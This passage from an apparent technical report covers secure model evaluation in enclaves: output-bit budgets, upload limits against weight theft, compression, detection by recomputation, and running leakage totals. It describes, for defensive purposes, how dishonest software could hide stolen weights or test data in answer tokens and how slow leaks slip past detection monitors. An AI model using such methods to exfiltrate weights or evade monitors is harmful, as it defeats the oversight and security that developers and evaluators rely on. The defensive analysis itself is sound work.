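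Oblivious memory access hides which table entry a program is looking up. The software stores the table in a secret random order and keeps recently used entries in a small separate store, which it searches in full every time. If the entry is already there, the software reads an unused dummy entry from the table instead, so every look-up produces one access to a new random address. After a set number of look-ups, it must reshuffle the table. The tree-based version of this technique, which avoids the reshuffling, made the tokenizer 19 times slower and tripled the average time to first token. Lee and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping 26 to 40 shuffled copies, using one while the others are reshuffled in the background, and by letting the GPU start on the first part of a prompt while the tokenizer works on the rest. Their method takes 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory. It worked less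 well for a small, fast model, whose first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on long prompts.

The length of a prompt remains visible and can help identify it. Lee and colleagues used 20,000 real prompts, so identifying one required 14.3 bits of information. Length alone provided 8.75 bits, leaving the equivalent of about 47 candidates. The exact number of look-ups narrowed this to about three, until the researchers added dummy look-ups to hide that number. Length could therefore identify many of an evaluator's questions if they come from a public bank. It reveals much less about unpublished questions, and the evaluator can reduce the risk further by writing questions of similar length.

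The attack on inactive neurons is simpler to prevent. The parties can run the whole model on GPUs, or agree on software that reads all the weights every time, which gives up at most about a twofold speed-up. The evaluator can check for this when reviewing the code, if the owner lets it see the relevant part. A neutral host would also help, because it would control the memory but not have the weights. It could still attempt the tokenizer attack, which doesn't require the weights.

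## Limits on queries and on total output

A limit on how much data leaves the enclave works against any method of copying, whereas detectors and altered answers protect only against the kinds their designers had in mind. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

The same bound follows from counting guesses. Suppose the recipient of a result can receive at most 2^*b* different ones. It can prepare one guess at a secret for each possible result, so it has at most 2^*b* guesses, and

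chance of guessing the secret ≤ 2^*b* × chance of the most likely secret.

A random six-digit code has a million possible values. After six bits of output, the recipient has at most a 64 in a million chance of guessing it. Clever prompts and unlimited computing power don't change this limit. But the bit count has to include everything the recipient can observe, such as the release time and whether the run crashed.

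Limiting the average leakage gives weaker protection. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a "leakage ledger" for a system in which a small model on a user's device reads a private document and a large model in the cloud helps it write answers. The ledger limits how strongly the document can influence each answer. At a budget of 4 nats, or about 5.8 bits, the paper's theorem still allows the cloud up to a 34% chance of guessing a six-digit code, because an average limit permits answers that usually reveal nothing but sometimes contain the whole code.

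Noise can lower a fixed limit further. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) applies this to online advertising, where an unchecked model in the browser assigns each user a label. A small, checked program adds noise to the label and releases it to each website at most once a week. Even a malicious model can send at most about 5.3 bits per website per week. An enclave could reverse 10% of its pass/fail verdicts at random, which would lower the maximum leak from 1 bit per verdict to 0.53, but one verdict in ten would be wrong.

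### A transcript compared with the weights

Suppose an evaluator receives 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the total is at most

1,000 × 500 × 17 = 8.5 million bits,

or about one megabyte. The weights of a large model take up roughly a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how many evaluations of this size it would take to carry out various secrets, if every bit were available for the purpose.

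| What leaves | Approximate size | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| List of ten test topics | 78 bits | 1 |
| One test question, compressed | 1,000 bits | 1 |
| Test of 200 questions, compressed | 200,000 bits | 1 |
| S1, a small set of reasoning traces used for distillation | 87 million bits | About 10 |
| The weights, compressed 16-fold | 500 billion bits | 59,000 |
| The weights | 8 trillion bits | 940,000 |

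A budget of 8.5 million bits is therefore too small to leak the weights, even if a dishonest scoring program reads them inside the enclave and hides a piece in every token. It doesn't rule out distillation, because the 1,000 answers contain a tenth as much text as S1, which may be enough to teach a capable student model a narrow skill. If the model owner also gets a copy of the transcript, the whole test could leak to them, since the budget is 40 times the size of the test.

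The parties therefore need a separate budget for each recipient, based on the smallest secret they want to keep from it. They can give the evaluator full transcripts if their only concern is that it might copy the weights, but they can give the owner only a few scores if they want to keep it from learning the topic list.

The enclave also has to count the bits regardless of what they appear to contain. Baker and colleagues warn that harmless-looking outputs could encode a model or dataset.

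### Upload limits on public services

Proposals to protect model weights by limiting uploads date from 2024. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as limiting a server's uploads to what its customers need, and compressing the answers so that the limit can be lower.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. These controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and the company's security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the controls among its notable security measures and described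 its weights as "multi-terabyte".

A public service sends out so much text that a limit can only slow a thief down. Brown and colleagues estimate the delay as

days needed = size of the stolen file / (bits per account per day × accounts × share of bits that can hide data).

One paper considers a thief who uses 200,000 accounts to steal a model whose weights total 28.8 trillion bits. Each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, a tenth of which can hide stolen data. The theft would take 6,000 days, or about 190 if the thief first compressed the weights 32-fold. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%.

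An enclave that runs one evaluation and then shuts down can have a fixed limit on its total output instead of a daily limit, so an attacker can't extract more by waiting.

### How far weights and text can be compressed

Brown and colleagues report compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of 16, to 1.15 bits per weight. If each weight originally took up 16 bits, the factor is closer to 14. After retraining on a billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression.

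The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, although the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but they did not test the resulting model.

Scher and Thiergart warn that compression could undermine both upload limits and treaty limits on the connections between computing clusters. Compression matters much less when each evaluation can output only one megabyte, because extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 5,900 evaluations even at 160-fold compression. The limit protects small models less, since the compressed 1.5-billion-weight model would fit into about 200 transcripts.

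Text also compresses well, which helps the defender. A public language model can predict each token of an answer, and a token it gives probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* bits to store, so likely tokens take up very little space. The recipient can restore the exact text. Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot answers to 18% of their original size this way, and to 9% with versions of the public model adapted to particular subjects.

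Asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression saved more space. On competition maths, the compressed rewrite took up 3.9% of the original size, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered this to 3.4%. At 3.4%, the 1,000 answers in the example would need about 290,000 bits instead of 8.5 million.

Hidden data usually makes text harder to predict and therefore harder to compress, so a lower budget leaves less room for it. A lower budget doesn't make the answers less useful for distillation, because lossless compression removes only what the public model could already predict. The enclave should score the original answers before it releases rewritten or otherwise altered ones.

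### Ten yes-or-no answers

In a study from April 2026, Rinberg and colleagues also tested how much a strong model could help a weak one with only ten bits. The weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to solve a problem and then wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. They report that this recovered 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

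Much of the improvement did not come from Opus. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions. The table shows the share of problems that Haiku solved after revision, out of those that Opus could solve and Haiku initially got wrong.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
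| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Opus's answers added at most 9 percentage points. On algebra and competition maths, Haiku did better without them. The headline figure of 72% comes from only 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct solution when answering, so the experiment may overstate how much a strong model could help with unsolved problems. In 31% of the successful revisions, all of Opus's answers were "yes", which suggests that Haiku only needed to check its own work in those cases.

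Better questions made the ten bits more useful. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, Haiku solved 51.5% of the programming problems and 13.1% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator with good questions could therefore learn more from a few bits than the headline comparisons suggest. But Haiku received help with one problem at a time, and the experiment did not test whether training on many such answers would give it a lasting ability.

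### Checking answers by recomputing them

Dishonest software around a model could hide a message in an answer by changing some of its tokens. An enclave can look for such changes by regenerating the answer with a trusted copy of the model, which should produce the same tokens from the same prompt and random seed. Rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and the software can hide a message in changes that look like rounding errors.

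Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated that this check cuts the amount of data a thief can send out to less than 0.5% of the original for a model with 30 billion weights. If a server sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The check depends on trustworthy records of the prompts and seeds. If it covers only a sample of answers, the thief must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a particular set of weights.

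Very slow leaks can still go undetected. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a monitor that combines weak evidence from many answers. The monitor missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a 200-item test with 500-token answers could carry 3,000 hidden bits. That is far too little to steal weights, but if the owner sees the answers, it is enough to reveal three compressed test questions or the whole topic list.

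Recomputing the answers on the trusted copy also can't detect a model whose weights make it reveal the test questions, because the copy has the same weights and so gives the same answers.

### Limits on prompts, runs and versions

Repeated evaluations need limits on the number of prompts, runs and model versions, and each limit makes the results less precise. The table shows how limiting prompts affects the results for a model whose true accuracy is 17%, if the evaluator raises an alarm at 20%.

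| Prompts | Most bits in the answers | Most bits in the score | Standard error of the score | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 425,000 | 5.7 | 5.3 points | 34% |
| 200 | 1.7 million | 7.7 | 2.7 points | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 million | 10.0 | 1.2 points | Under 1% |

A limit on prompts is useful when the evaluator receives the answers, because the number of bits it receives grows in proportion to the number of prompts. When only the score leaves the enclave, the limit reduces leakage very little. Cutting a test from 1,000 questions to 50 removes about four bits and makes the standard error more than four times as large, so in this case the evaluator should ask as many questions as is practical.

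Limiting the number of runs usually sacrifices less precision. Suppose that half of the score's variance on a 200-item test comes from the choice of questions and half from randomness in the model's answers. One run has a standard error of 2.7 points, three runs reduce it to 2.2, and ten reduce it to 2.0. More runs can't bring it below 1.9 because the questions stay the same, so a limit of three runs loses very little precision.

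The enclave can also repeat the test internally and release only the average. Ten separate scores can carry up to 77 bits, but their average has 2,001 possible values and carries at most 11 bits. For scores, the parties should therefore limit the number of releases instead of the number of runs.

Limiting the number of model versions tested makes it harder to measure how a model is changing. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 monthly versions, each on 200 new questions, and fits a straight line to the scores. The estimated total change has a standard error of about 2.4 points. With four versions spread evenly over the same period, the standard error rises to 3.6 points, but the most the owner can learn from the scores falls from 92 bits to 31, well below the 78 needed for the topic list.

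### One running total across sessions

A limit on each session doesn't prevent an owner or evaluator from combining results across sessions. Yuan and colleagues describe a ledger that adds up the budgets of separate answers about one document. An evaluation programme could keep a similar running total for each secret and each recipient. This total would count everything the enclave releases, whereas a privacy budget determines how much noise protects a single test item.

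Before each run, the enclave would deduct the largest possible size of the result from the remaining output allowance. If it waited until after the run, a party that could crash the run at the right moment might receive information that was never deducted.

Suppose the owner may receive at most 40 bits about a 200-item test, roughly half of what the topic list requires. The parties can divide these bits in several ways. The standard errors below are for a model with a true accuracy of 17% and include typical rounding error.

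| Number of results | Format | Standard error of each result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exact score | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 16 bands of 6.25 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 4 bands of 25 points | 7.7 points |

The bands can vary in width. Narrow bands around the alarm threshold would keep most of the precision where the evaluator needs it.

The running total must remain after the enclave deletes everything else. If the owner hosts the enclave and the total is in an ordinary file, the owner could restore an old copy, making bits that were already used available again. Baker and colleagues, writing about records of computing work, suggest that chips could securely store a count of the certificates they have issued. The same kind of storage could hold the running total. Alternatively, the enclave could sign a receipt after each session and start again only when both parties present the latest one.

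A separate device could check the enclave's count of output bytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures all traffic into and out of a computing cluster, so that parties who distrust each other can verify it later. Such a gateway could count the bytes that leave even if the enclave's own software were faulty.

The total should carry over to a new version of a model, because answers from the old version are still useful for copying the model. New test questions can start a new total for their wording, but if they cover the same topics, the total for the topic list has to continue.

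### Retiring tests and preventing split requests

The evaluator can retire a set of test questions after releasing a fixed number of results from it. If the evaluator has 1,000 questions, uses 200 at a time and retires each set after five results, it can release 25 results in all. Sets of 100 questions would allow 50 results, but the standard error of each result would rise from 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

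Retiring a test also makes it harder to compare model versions. If half of the variance comes from the choice of questions, as assumed earlier, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points when both are run on the same test and 3.8 points when they are run on different tests. The owner could avoid this loss of precision by keeping the old version, so that the enclave can run both versions on the new test and release only the difference between their scores. That difference carries at most 8.7 bits, about one more than a single score.

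Organisations can easily avoid individual limits by splitting a request among themselves. Five allied institutes that may each receive 1.7 million bits could together collect the 8.5 million bits in the 1,000-answer example. An owner could also submit versions of its model through several subsidiaries. The parties can prevent both by setting one limit for each secret, so that all evaluators share one allowance for a model and all owners who might cooperate share one allowance for a test.

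Honest evaluators then have to share the allowance too. If five institutes divide 1,000 prompts equally, each can ask only 200, and the standard error of its score rises from 1.2 to 2.7 points. They can recover the lost precision by pooling their scores if their tests measure the same ability. The agreement should reserve a share of the prompts for each institute, because the first to run its test could otherwise use them all.

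A shared limit adds little protection for a model that is already on sale, because evaluators can collect far more answers from the public service. It is most useful for unreleased models and for tests with safeguards switched off, where the enclave may be the only source of answers.
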